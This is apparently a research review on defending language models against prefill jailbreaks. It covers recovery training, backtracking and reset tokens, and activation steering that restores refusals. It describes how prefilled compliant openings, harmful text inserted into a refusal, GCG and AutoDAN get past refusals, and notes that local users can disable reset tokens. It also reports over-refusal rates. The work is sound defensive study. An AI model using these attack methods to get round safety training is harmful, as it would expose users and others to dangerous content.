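The training cut the success rate of attacks with 40 prefilled tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The rate after training still rose slightly with depth, from 2.8% at 5 tokens to 2.9% at 10 and 3.4% at 20. Training also moved the probabilities of later tokens in harmful answers much further from those of the base model.

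The training also helped against attacks that do not use a prefill. GCG searches for a string that makes the model comply when the attacker appends it to the request. Its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Another attack samples many answers under different generation settings until one is harmful, and its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Both attacks work mainly by getting the model past its opening refusal, and a model that can also refuse later has more chances to stop.

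Recovery training reduced usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Few ordinary requests sound dangerous, however, so that test is a poor measure of over-refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, who used recovery-trained models as a baseline in *Any-Depth Alignment*, write that this training often pushes over-refusal to double-digit rates. Their own figures for Gemma 2 9B show no such increase. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, the recovery-trained version refused 12.8% and the original 14.0%. They did find more over-refusal in Llama 2, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

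### Beyond the depths in the training data

Qi and colleagues tested prefills of up to 40 tokens, well inside the range they had trained on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues put a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B through their deep-prefill test, which looks for a refusal in the 50 tokens after the prefill. At 500 tokens, where the original model almost never refused, the recovery-trained version refused 58.1% of the time on AdvBench, 56.0% on JailbreakBench, 61.3% on StrongREJECT and 47.0% on HEx-PHI. (These are refusal rates, so they are not comparable with the 4.5% above.)

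The researchers conclude that recovery training "merely pushes the failure point deeper", so attackers can respond with longer prefills. That is a fair practical warning, but at 500 tokens, five times the greatest depth in Qi and colleagues' recipe, the model kept roughly half to two thirds of its ability to refuse. If it had learned to refuse only within the first 100 tokens, it should do about as badly at 500 as the original model. If it had learned to stop at any depth, it should do as well at 500 as at 100, where it refused about 90% of the time. The actual rates lie between these two predictions.

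Lyu and colleagues provide a finer test. They also trained models on recovery examples, but cut every harmful answer at the same depth of 50 tokens. Prefill attacks on HEx-PHI then had these success rates:

| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

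All three models resisted attacks better at 25 tokens than at 50, the only depth they were trained at, so they did not simply learn to refuse at one position. For Llama 2, the attack success rate climbs steadily through 50 tokens, as one would expect if the ability to refuse weakens gradually with depth. For Llama 3.1, it jumps from 4.2% to 20.6% just after the training depth, which looks more like a boundary. Most attacks on Llama 3.1 still failed at 100 tokens, twice the training depth.

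Overall, these results fit an ability to stop that fades with length better than a cutoff that training moved later. It is less clear why the ability fades. A longer harmful text may itself make the model more likely to continue, or it may resemble the training examples less. Training on harmful responses cut off at up to 500 tokens would help separate these explanations. If the model then refused as often at 500 tokens as at 100, the effect of the longer text itself could not have been the main obstacle.

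Models can also easily lose the ability to stop partway through a harmful response. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless Alpaca instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues report that their recovery-trained model loses less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. Both results can be true because a model may keep refusing direct requests after losing the ability to stop late in a response.

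### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

The recovery examples so far all put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues think this leaves a gap, because models also tend to continue a harmful passage that interrupts a refusal. Their results with the recovery-trained Llama 2 support this. With 25 tokens of harmful text, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time when the text opened the answer and 18.4% when it interrupted a refusal.

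They therefore designed training that covers later positions. For each request they take a written refusal and consider 32 random points at which a 50-token harmful passage could interrupt it. At each point they compute

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(\text{harmful continuation}) - \max_j \frac{1}{|r_j|}\log p_\theta(r_j).$$

The first term is the average log-probability per token of the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second is the same average for whichever of four short refusals $r_j$ is most likely under the model, where $|r_j|$ is the refusal's length in tokens. A high $\Phi$ means that the model assigns a much higher probability per token to continuing the harmful text than to refusing. The researchers pick the point with the highest $\Phi$ and train the model to return to the refusal from there. They compute $\Phi$ with the current model, so training keeps shifting to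 the points that are still weak.

The table compares this worst-point training with recovery training at a fixed depth, using 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Model | Inside a refusal: recovery training | Inside a refusal: worst-point training | At the start: recovery training | At the start: worst-point training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 10.4% | 29.0% | 23.1% |
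| Gemma 2 9B | 24.8% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Worst-point training greatly reduced the success of attacks that insert harmful text into a refusal. On plain prefills, where the answer is harmful from its first word, it made no difference for Llama 2, helped Llama 3.1 and hurt Gemma 2. The models may have learned to resume an interrupted refusal, which is probably easier than starting one in the middle of a harmful answer.

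### Deeper effects without recovery examples

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) changed the order of the training data instead of adding harmful openings. It used DPO, a preference-training method that keeps the model close to a fixed reference model. Training started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose refusals had already been removed, so that any safe behavior in the results would come from this training.

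To order the pairs of safe and unsafe answers by difficulty, they had the untrained model answer each request and checked whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe one. Pairs where it was closer to the safe answer count as easy. Training runs in three stages, from easy to hard, and within each stage the pool of eligible pairs gradually widens to include harder ones. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference for the next. This presumably allows larger changes to build up, since the model no longer has to stay close to where it started.

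To see how deep the changes went, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe answers and measured how much less likely each token had become:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. In terms of probability, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely in the first case and about 8,100 times less likely in the second. Prefill attacks also succeeded less often:

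| Model | Standard DPO | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero, and scores on two general tests changed by about three percentage points at most.

These results show that preference training can affect tokens well past the opening of a response without recovery examples. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can stop partway. $\delta(t)$ covers only the exact words of one unsafe answer, and a model can make those words thousands of times less likely but still continue harmfully in other words. That may be why attacks on Llama 3 still succeeded 29.1% of the time. The attack figures also count harmful outputs rather than refusals.

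### A token for starting again

All these methods require the model to switch to a refusal mid-sentence, where a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that when a harmful prompt breaks off mid-sentence, models tend to finish the sentence with harmful content and refuse only after it ends. Backtracking avoids this problem by giving the model a special token that marks the text so far as unsafe. The model can then begin a new answer that doesn't have to fit the grammar of the old one.

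*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write a reset token and then a fresh answer. Once the model finishes, the software returns only the text after the token. The discarded text stays in the context while the model writes the replacement, and the researchers suggest that this can help make the replacement safer. For the model, a reset is therefore much like a recovery example with a marker between the harmful text and the refusal.

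The researchers trained two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, in two stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. For this stage, they cut unsafe answers at random points and kept only the partial answers that a safety classifier flagged as already unsafe. The models learned to follow these with the reset token and a safe answer. As in recovery training, they did not learn to predict the unsafe text.

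The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of pairs. After an unsafe beginning, the preferred text resets and gives a safe answer, while the rejected text continues. After a safe beginning, the preferred text continues, while the rejected text resets and gives an unsafe answer. The two texts in a pair share a beginning, so its probability cancels out of the DPO loss, and training acts only from the point where the model resets or continues.

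Nearly all the benefit came from the second stage. On 1,033 prompts from four safety benchmarks, Llama used the reset token on 0.2% of the prompts after the first stage and 49.9% after the second, while Gemma went from 2.4% to 60.6%. Compared with models fine-tuned on the same data without resets, the rate of unsafe outputs was 1.5% instead of 5.3% for Llama and 6.1% instead of 10.6% for Gemma. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, did not drop.

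Resets also worked well against prefills, in which an attacker begins the answer with a compliant phrase. Llama reset 98.9% of the time, and reset training lowered the attack success rate from 85.0% to 2.6% for Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% for Gemma. These prefills were short, so the results don't show whether the models can abandon a long answer. Other attacks still often succeeded, including AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites jailbreak prompts and worked 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma.

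### Undoing only the offending passage

Starting again makes sense when the whole answer is harmful. But if a model writes three pages of useful code and one offensive comment, a reset discards nearly all the useful work. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that removes only the comment. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the offending passage to identify exactly what needs replacing, writes a replace token, and then gives a substitute before carrying on. The method can use different tokens for different kinds of violation, which lets an operator adjust how strict the model is about each.

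For training, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which a good answer turns harmful at some point, along with safe replacements for the harmful parts. They then tested an attack using 100 prefills that start helpfully and continue into the beginning of a toxic passage. The attack succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary Gemma 2 9B chat model, 45% against a version with resetting and 9% against BSAFE.

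The 45% result suggests that resetting does not carry over well to the middle of an answer, but the comparison has weaknesses. Sel, Li and colleagues attribute the resetting method to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery training has no reset token, so it is unclear which method they compared. BSAFE was also trained on answers built the same way as those in the test.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, dropped the repetition. Their model writes a token for the type of violation, then a command to go back a given number of tokens. The software deletes that many tokens from what the user sees. As with the reset token, the deleted text stays in the model's context.

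Supervised training comes first here too. The researchers take a safe answer, insert a harmful passage and train the model to write the command and then continue with the original text. Since they start from the safe answer, they know exactly how much to delete and what should come next. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers and a second language model, the critic, looks for harmful passages. The rewards are:

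| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes nothing harmful and does not backtrack | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and does not backtrack | −1 |
| Removes a harmful passage and continues with safe, useful text | +1 |
| Removes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracks when there was nothing harmful to remove | −0.5 |

Recovery examples teach a model to react to harmful text that someone else wrote, so the reinforcement learning stage has the model practise on its own mistakes. The researchers tested several Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests from the LMSYS benchmark. The ordinary chat models gave harmful output for 24% to 28% of the requests. Supervised backtracking reduced this to between 14% and 17%, and reinforcement learning to 1% or 2%. Attacks that inserted a harmful passage in the middle of the answer succeeded 68% to 81% of the time against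 the ordinary models, 3% to 6% after supervised training and 3% to 7% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore improved on supervised training only when the model had written the harmful text itself.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes the model less inclined to write harmful text at all. Their ablation gives this only modest support. When they blocked the backtracking tokens, the rate of harmful output on LMSYS rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary chat model's 24%. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of the answer raised it to 7%. This may be because writing a harmful passage and then deleting it earns the same +1 reward as never writing it, so the reward doesn't discourage such passages if the model deletes them. Most of the model's safety therefore depends on backtracking, and some of it depends on backtracking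 midway through the answer.

### False resets, delays and text already on the screen

A model that can discard its own text may do so too often. Llama used the reset token on 49.9% of the safety prompts, although a comparable model without resets gave unsafe output on only about 5% of them. Many of the discarded beginnings were therefore probably harmless, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that such false resets occur.

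Their preference pairs may be part of the reason. In the pairs meant to discourage false resets, the rejected text contains both a needless reset and an unsafe answer after it. The model can reduce the loss by making the unsafe answer less likely, without changing the probability of the reset. The researchers mention, but did not try, pairs with a safe answer on both sides, which would target the reset itself. False resets seem to occur mainly on requests that are or sound dangerous, since the models almost never reset in evaluations unrelated to safety. Sel, Keshava and colleagues penalise needless backtracking directly, with the reward of −0.5.

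False resets slow the system down. On the safety prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system would produce about 12% less usable text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown and kept the model about as safe, but lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe output. Deleting single passages is more efficient. The 2026 method saves about 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE because it doesn't repeat the harmful text, but it takes roughly 800 hours of GPU time to train each model.

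An operator can adjust the score of the reset token to balance speed against safety, but anyone else who controls the software can also adjust it to switch resets off. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume that attackers cannot interfere with the token. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but not for a model that people run on their own machines, where a user can block the token as easily as they can prefill an answer.

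Backtracking also can't take back text the user has already read. Recovery training leaves the harmful opening in the answer, with a refusal after it. The reset method removes the opening only when the software returns the finished answer, so a chat service that displays words as the model writes them would already have shown it. Sel, Keshava and colleagues propose holding back the most recent tokens in a small buffer. A 50-token buffer would completely hide a 40-token passage, but if the model wrote 200 tokens before backtracking, the user would already have seen the first 150. The measured drops in unsafe output are based on the text after deletion, so they overstate the protection when the user can see the text before it is deleted.

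### Whether the training added an ability or brought one out

Recovery training needed only 256 safety examples, and the trained models could often refuse at depths not covered in training. This suggests that the models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and write refusals, and that training mainly had to connect these two abilities at later positions. Harmless fine-tuning quickly removed the ability to recover, which also fits the idea that training added only a weak connection between existing abilities.

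Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model that can stop partway through an answer after training may not have been able to before. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach this ability if the rule is simple, such as refusing whenever the answer so far contains dangerous instructions.

Researchers could test this more directly by steering an ordinary model and its recovery-trained version with the same refusal signal at the same late positions. If both stopped equally often, that would mean the ordinary model could already turn the signal into a refusal, and recovery training had mainly taught the model to produce the signal late in an answer. If only the recovery-trained version stopped, that would mean the training had taught it to turn the signal into a refusal. None of these training studies makes that comparison.

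Fine-tuning may rotate the refusal direction, so the researchers would have to compute it separately for each model and match the steering strengths. They would also need prefills that the recovery-trained model continues when it isn't steered, because otherwise it would refuse regardless of the vector. There would be plenty of these at 500 tokens, where the Gemma model failed to refuse within the 50-token window in 39% to 53% of cases.

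## Adding a harm signal to early and late parts of a prefilled answer

The training studies don't show whether an ordinary model would refuse late in an answer if given the missing signal. Kwon made the most direct comparison of early and late positions by adding a harm direction to different parts of a prefilled answer. Steering the first half of a short window raised the refusal rate from 3% to 42%, while steering the second half raised it only to 6%, even at double strength.

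Kwon concludes that the signal has to arrive early. The experiment is weaker evidence about late refusal than it appears from these numbers, because "late" here means roughly the 8th to the 18th generated token. The late injection also skipped the prefill and probably left only about ten tokens for a refusal to appear in.

### The model and the harm direction

Kwon ran the position tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model small enough to run without a graphics card. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Kwon prefilled each answer with the four tokens "Sure, here is", and the model continued with greedy decoding. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

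The harm direction comes from the classifier, or probe, that Kwon trained to tell harmful from harmless requests. The probe is a logistic regression, which estimates

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}x+b)}},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at the last prompt token and training sets $w$ and $b$. Moving $x$ along $w$ raises the estimated probability of harm. Scaling $w$ to length 1 gives the harm direction $\hat d$, and the intervention at layer 12 is

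$$x' = x+\alpha N\hat d,$$

where $N$ is the typical length of a state at that layer. At $\alpha=1$, the added vector is therefore as long as the state itself. This is a large push. If the state were perpendicular to the harm direction, it would turn by 45 degrees.

### What the probe reads on requests the model fulfils

Kwon found high harm scores for fulfilled requests in four models from three families, not only in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with averages between 0.91 and 0.98. These scores show that the models encoded something about the request, but not that this information still influenced the answer.

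To look for such an influence, Kwon used a weaker prefill, "I understand you're asking". Of 70 harmful requests, the model refused 41 and fulfilled 29. If we pick one refused and one fulfilled request at random, the refused one has the higher harm score 63% of the time at layer 12 and 72% at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance. So the harm signal seems to influence whether the model refuses, and a more committed opening overrides it. A stronger signal could plausibly bring refusals back.

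The probe may not measure harm alone. Kwon trained it at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues had found signs of the decision to refuse. The training data were harmful requests that the model normally refuses and harmless ones that it mostly accepts, so harm and refusal are closely correlated.

The probe seems to do more than predict refusal. The model refused 59% of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest, yet their average harm score was only about 0.22. However, the probe's scores depend on wording. They averaged 0.97 for harmful requests from AdvBench and 0.49 for harmful requests from XSTest.

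Kwon also tried to isolate the decision to refuse by subtracting the average state for fulfilled requests from the average for refused ones, using the 70 requests with the weaker prefill. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (absolute cosine similarity 0.06). Adding it after "Sure, here is" produced a refusal rate of at most 7% at layer 12 and 0% at layer 27. The harm direction was therefore the better candidate for the position tests, although it may represent a mixture of harm and refusal.

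### Refusal rates by position

The test window covers 22 positions, made up of the four prefill tokens and 18 generated tokens. The first half is the prefill and the first seven generated tokens, and the second half is generated tokens 8 to 18.

On 100 harmful requests, steering the whole window at normal strength gave a refusal rate of 41%, about the same as steering only the first half (42%). Steering only the start of the answer gave 9%, and steering only the second half gave 6%, compared with 3% without steering.

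To check whether the midpoint was a lucky choice, Kwon moved the boundary and tested 60 requests at normal strength:

| Part of the window steered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Start only | 10% |
| First third | 50% |
| First half | 57% |
| First two thirds | 55% |
| Whole window | 50% |
| Second half | 5% |

Steering only the first third, which ends at about the third generated token, works about as well as steering all positions. The results of 50%, 55% and 57% differ by at most four requests.

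Part of this pattern follows from the order of events. If a refusal begins in the opening words, later steering is not needed to produce it. The comparison also shows that continued steering did not produce refusals for the other requests, about half of the total, on which early steering had failed.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the wording and length of the prefill. In a test on 50 requests, Kwon steered all the prefill positions and varied how many generated tokens to steer as well. After the short prefill "Sure,", the refusal rate was 86% whether the steering covered the first third of the window or all of it. After "Sure, here is a detailed step-by-step guide:", it was 12% for the first third and 6% for the whole window.

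That longer prefill is about 11 tokens long, and in the main test the answer also contains 11 tokens of compliant text when the second half begins. The late injection may therefore have failed for the same reason as the injection after the long prefill, because the compliant text already in place made the model very likely to keep complying. These tests all used the same injection strength, so they don't show whether a stronger injection would have worked.

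*J-Anchor* (2026), which is about defending models against prefill attacks, distinguishes short fixed prefills, such as a compliant opening, from deep ones that contain several sentences or part of an answer. Kwon's prefills are all of the short kind, but a different experiment has restored refusals 500 tokens into an answer.

### Strength at each position and total dose

Steering more positions also adds more of the vector in total, so a wider band might work better for that reason alone. Kwon therefore varied position and strength separately. If strength 1 at one position counts as one unit, the seven conditions compare as follows:

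| Positions steered | Strength | Units in the window | Units in the first half | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 22 | 11 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 11 | 11 | 42% |
| First half | 2 | 22 | 22 | 47% |
| Second half | 2 | 22 | 0 | 6% |
| All | 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 0% |
| Every other | 1 | 11 | 5 or 6 | 1% |
| Every other | 2 | 22 | 10 or 12 | 48% |

Steering all 22 positions at half strength adds up to 11 units, the same total as steering the first 11 at full strength, but the refusal rates are 0% and 42% respectively. If only the total over the window mattered, the two rates would be about equal. Kwon infers that each position has a threshold between half and full strength, and that steering below it has almost no effect, however many positions it covers.

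One would expect a threshold with greedy decoding. In an invented example, the token that continues the answer scores 6 points higher than the token that starts a refusal. Full-strength steering shifts the difference by 8 points, so the refusal token ends up 2 points ahead. Half-strength steering shifts it by 4, so the refusal token is still 2 points behind and the model writes the same token as before. Repeating the half-strength steering at the next position doesn't help if it falls equally short there.

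The results of steering every other position fit this account less well. At strength 1, each of the 11 steered positions received as much of the harm signal as the positions in the successful first-half condition, but the refusal rate was 1%. Kwon notes that this pattern needed the higher strength, which a threshold at each position does not explain alone.

The total number of units added in the first half of the window fits the refusal rates in all seven rows. When that total was 10 or more, the refusal rate was between 41% and 48%, and when it was 6 or less, the rate was between 0% and 6%. This makes sense mechanically, because units in the second half can't contribute to a refusal that begins before they are added. A strong push at half the positions can also match a normal push at all of them, by the exchange rate Zhu and Zhu derived.

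Both accounts require a threshold, but one applies it to each position and the other to the combined early signal. The half-strength result rules out a budget spread over the whole window. Seven conditions on one model are too few to settle much more.

### Steering without the prefill tokens

Kwon tested adding the harm direction only at early generated tokens, leaving the four prefill tokens unsteered. The model refused 3% of the time when the steering covered generated tokens 1 to 7 and 0% in another version of the test, compared with 57% when the steering included the prefill. Seven units of early steering are therefore not enough to make the model refuse often if none of them fall on the prefill.

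Kwon concludes that the signal has to be added to the prefill, and that also steering the next few tokens strengthens the effect. The 10% result for the start of the answer complicates this. Kwon describes that condition in one place as the onset alone and in another as the prefill plus the onset. If it included the prefill, then steering the prefill had little effect unless the generated tokens that follow were steered too, and steering only those generated tokens had no effect.

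There are two plausible reasons why the prefill matters so much. The state at its last token determines the first generated token, so steering that begins later can't affect that token. Later tokens also still attend to the prefill, and Kwon found that blocking this attention restores some refusals.

This result changes how to interpret the comparison between early and late steering, because the second half of the window also contains no prefill tokens. At normal strength, steering the second half gave a refusal rate of 5%, and steering generated tokens 1 to 7 gave 3%, so early steering did no better than late steering when neither included the prefill. The gap between 42% and 6% could therefore come entirely from leaving out the prefill.

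Kwon had discarded an earlier version of the position test for a related reason. In that version, the band covering all positions included the prefill, but the two half-bands did not. The redesigned test includes the prefill in the first half, which makes that half comparable with the full band. The second half is still at a disadvantage because it excludes the prefill.

A fairer test of lateness would be to steer the prefill and generated tokens 8 to 18, skipping the first seven generated tokens. A refusal rate near 42% would mean the early generated tokens had no special role, while a rate near 10% would mean the signal has to continue through the first few words. Kwon doesn't report this condition.

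### Random vectors and replaced states

Some of the refusals come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. As a control, Kwon steered with 24 random vectors perpendicular to the harm direction. When Kwon steered the whole answer at layer 12, the refusal rate was 48% with the harm direction and averaged 14% with the random vectors, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46).

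The effect also appeared on new requests. When the harm direction was computed from one set of AdvBench requests and tested on 100 others, the refusal rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random vectors.

The random vectors' effects varied widely, with some producing no refusals and at least one producing a refusal rate of 60%. At layer 8, four random vectors produced higher refusal rates than the harm direction, which produced 33%. Random vectors can presumably cause refusals because the harmful request is still in the context, so a model whose answer is disrupted may fall back on refusing.

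Kwon reports random controls for steering the whole answer but none for the separate bands, so it is unclear how much of the 42% in the first half depends on the harm direction in particular. The missing control matters less for the second half, where steering has almost no effect.

Kwon also replaced the state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests at the end of the prompt. This raised the refusal rate far more than adding a signal did, to between 97% and 100% depending on the layer. But the average state for harmless requests raised it just as much, in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

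The refusals therefore can't come from harm information in the substituted state. Kwon classes the effect as generic disruption. A more specific possibility is that both averages come from the point where the model is about to begin an answer, so the substitution largely cancels "Sure, here is" and lets the model start again with the harmful request still in its context. If so, the model could still refuse just after a compliant opening, and refusal depended more on interrupting the answer than on adding evidence of harm.

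### Steering only the answer or the whole conversation

Cheng and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, steered the prompt as well as the answer. Kwon compared this with steering only the answer, using the same direction and layer:

| Positions steered | Strength | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 48% | 12% |
| Prompt and answer | 1 | 58% | 40% |
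| Answer only | 1.5 | 74% | 28% |

At equal strength, steering the prompt too raised refusal of harmful requests by 10 percentage points and over-refusal by 28. Kwon explains that steering the prompt of a harmless request makes the request itself register as harmful. The prompt of a harmful request already has a high harm score, so raising it further helps little. Steering only the prompt did not restore refusals.

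Equal strength may not be a fair basis for comparison. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used much lower strengths when adding the vector to the whole prompt, so steering the prompt may be a stronger intervention. The comparison in the last row of the table doesn't depend on equal strength. Steering only the answer, but more strongly, produced more refusals of harmful requests than steering everything did, and still caused less over-refusal.

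However, the useful range is narrow. At strength 2, the generated text became incoherent. Even at strength 1, the model refused 12% of harmless requests because of an added signal unrelated to their content. The mechanism that turns the added vector into a refusal does not reliably distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

### How much room the late injection had

A refusal counts only if it appears in the scored text. The scored answers in the position test very probably ended at the 18th generated token, because Kwon describes the window as the prefill and "the 18 generated tokens", and a companion experiment that used the same bands generated exactly 18.

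If so, the late injection could affect at most ten of the 18 tokens that counted, because a vector added at the 8th generated token can first affect the 9th. A vector added at the 18th can't affect any of them. Early steering that includes the prefill can affect all 18. A phrase such as "I'm sorry" takes about three tokens, so a late refusal had to begin by about the 16th token to be counted.

Ten tokens would be enough if a model could stop anywhere, but models tend to finish a harmful sentence before they refuse. Kim and colleagues found this tendency and also showed that the end of the sentence plays a causal role. In two models with 4 billion parameters, they amplified neurons whose activity correlates with punctuation such as full stops. Doubling their activity led to more immediate refusals, while quadrupling it produced fewer refusals and more unrelated text.

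An answer that begins "Sure, here is" may well still be in its first sentence at the 18th generated token. If so, a late injection could have made the model more likely to refuse after that sentence without changing the scored text. Generating another hundred tokens after the last steered position would show whether this happened.

Too few remaining tokens can't be the only reason late steering failed, though. When Kwon steered generated tokens 1 to 7 but not the prefill, the model had about 17 tokens in which to refuse and almost never did. Leaving the prefill unsteered seems to be the larger problem, and the short answers make it harder to tell whether steering late adds to it.

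### Phrase matching and sampling

Phrase matching probably undercounts refusals, and late ones more than early ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard phrase list with two people's labels for 200 responses from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it found only 56% of the refusals, mostly because it missed indirect wording. The size of the problem varies between studies. Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

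Kwon checked the content of the answers that had no refusal phrase. Under the prefill alone, 48 of 50 answers had no such phrase, and 45 of those 48 were harmful on a manual reading. In that condition, the absence of a refusal phrase nearly always means the attack worked.

After steering with the harm direction, many of the remaining answers were evasive. One promised a guide to making an explosive device, then added "this is not real information". The phrase list counts this as a failure to refuse, although the answer is useless to an attacker. A model interrupted mid-sentence seems especially likely to write this kind of answer. Kwon's breakdown doesn't give separate figures for the late injection, so some of the apparent failures there may also have been evasions.

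The steering effect was also weaker when the model sampled its tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat services usually do. At a temperature of 0.7, the refusal rate after steering fell from 50% to 21%. The unsteered results hardly changed, with the model still refusing every harmful request without a prefill and none with the prefill.

This drop is consistent with the harm direction having only just made the refusing token the most likely one for many requests, as may have happened here. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it refuses every time in such cases, while sampling refuses only some of the time. Sampling should also produce a few refusals where the refusing token is slightly less likely than the alternative, but evidently too few to offset the refusals it lost.

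### Larger models and other layers

The position figures for the harm direction come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prefill was less effective in Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family, which still refused 24% of harmful requests, compared with 3% for the smaller model. An early signal might therefore work more easily in a larger model, or over a longer stretch of the answer, but this one comparison can't establish a trend. Struppek and colleagues tested larger open models but did not measure whether adding a signal at different positions would restore refusal.

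Kwon gives two different reasons for working at layer 12. One appendix calls it a representative middle layer, chosen without regard to the outcome of the steering. Another says that it did best among the layers in a preliminary test. In that test, which steered the answer at the best of three strengths, the refusal rates were:

| Layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 47% |
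| 10 | 3% | 53% |
| 12 | 70% | 17% |
| 14 | 23% | 3% |

Picking the best layer tends to exaggerate the refusal rate, and the rate at layer 12 fell from 70% to 48% in the later test on 100 requests. This exaggeration should matter less when comparing positions at the same layer.

The table also shows that testing a single layer can mislead. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering hardly worked even when it covered the start of the answer, so anyone testing only that layer would have concluded that the harm direction could not restore refusals at all. Kwon reports results for the late band only at layer 12, which worked best when steering began with the prefill. A different layer may work best when the model is already in the middle of a sentence.

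## Transplanting the refusing state and cutting attention to the prefill

At normal strength, the harm direction restored fewer than half of the refusals that the prefill had removed. Kwon restored more with a vector computed from the model's own refusals, which made the model refuse 74% of harmful requests that were not used to compute the vector. Kwon also blocked attention to the prefill from the early part of the answer. This restored fewer refusals than the vector did, but it is more informative about why prefilling works, because the same cut also reduces harmful text in a model without safety training.

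### A vector from the model's own refusals

Kwon ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on 260 harmful requests, once without a prefill, so that it refused, and once with "Sure, here is". In both runs, Kwon averaged the residual stream entering layer 12 over the early generated tokens, roughly the first half of an 18-token answer. The transplanted vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$d=\bar s_{\text{refusing}}-\bar s_{\text{prefilled}}.$$

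Kwon then prefilled the answers to 100 other harmful requests and added $d$ at chosen positions. Adding $d$ to the average prefilled state gives the average refusing state. Individual states differ from the average, and adding $d$ preserves those differences, so each state keeps what is specific to its request.

Kwon repeated the experiment at layer 16 of Phi-3-mini. The refusal rates were:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-3-mini |
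|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | about 0% | 1% |
| $d$ at the first position | 13% | 4% |
| $d$ over the first half | 74% | 69% |
| $d$ over the whole answer | 78% | 71% |
| Random vector of equal length | 0% | 2% |

Qwen's rate was 72% on the requests used to compute $d$, so the vector works just as well on new requests. The random control is cleaner here than it was for the harm direction, where random vectors also caused some refusals, so disturbance alone can't explain the effect of $d$.

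The experiment has no condition in which $d$ is added only in the second half, although Kwon writes that the second half adds nothing. Continuing the injection through the second half produced only four more refusals per 100 requests in Qwen, mostly because the early injection had already produced refusals for the others. It remains untested whether adding a refusing state only after ten tokens of compliance would stop the answer.

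It is also unclear whether the first-half condition included the prefill. Kwon says in one place that the injection covers early generated tokens, and in another that it uses the same bands as the position test, whose first half includes the prefill. This matters because the harm direction had almost no effect when the prefill was left out. If $d$ works on generated tokens alone, then a suitable vector can produce a refusal when added at those positions.

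### Why it works better than the harm direction

Kwon argues that the decision to refuse is spread over many dimensions, so transplanting the full state can restore it where a single direction cannot. The evidence comes from the 70 requests with the weaker prefill, where the best difference between averages ranked a refused request above a fulfilled one 73% of the time, while a linear classifier trained on the full state did so about 85% of the time. The classifier also did better in Qwen models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not in SmolLM2, a model from another family.

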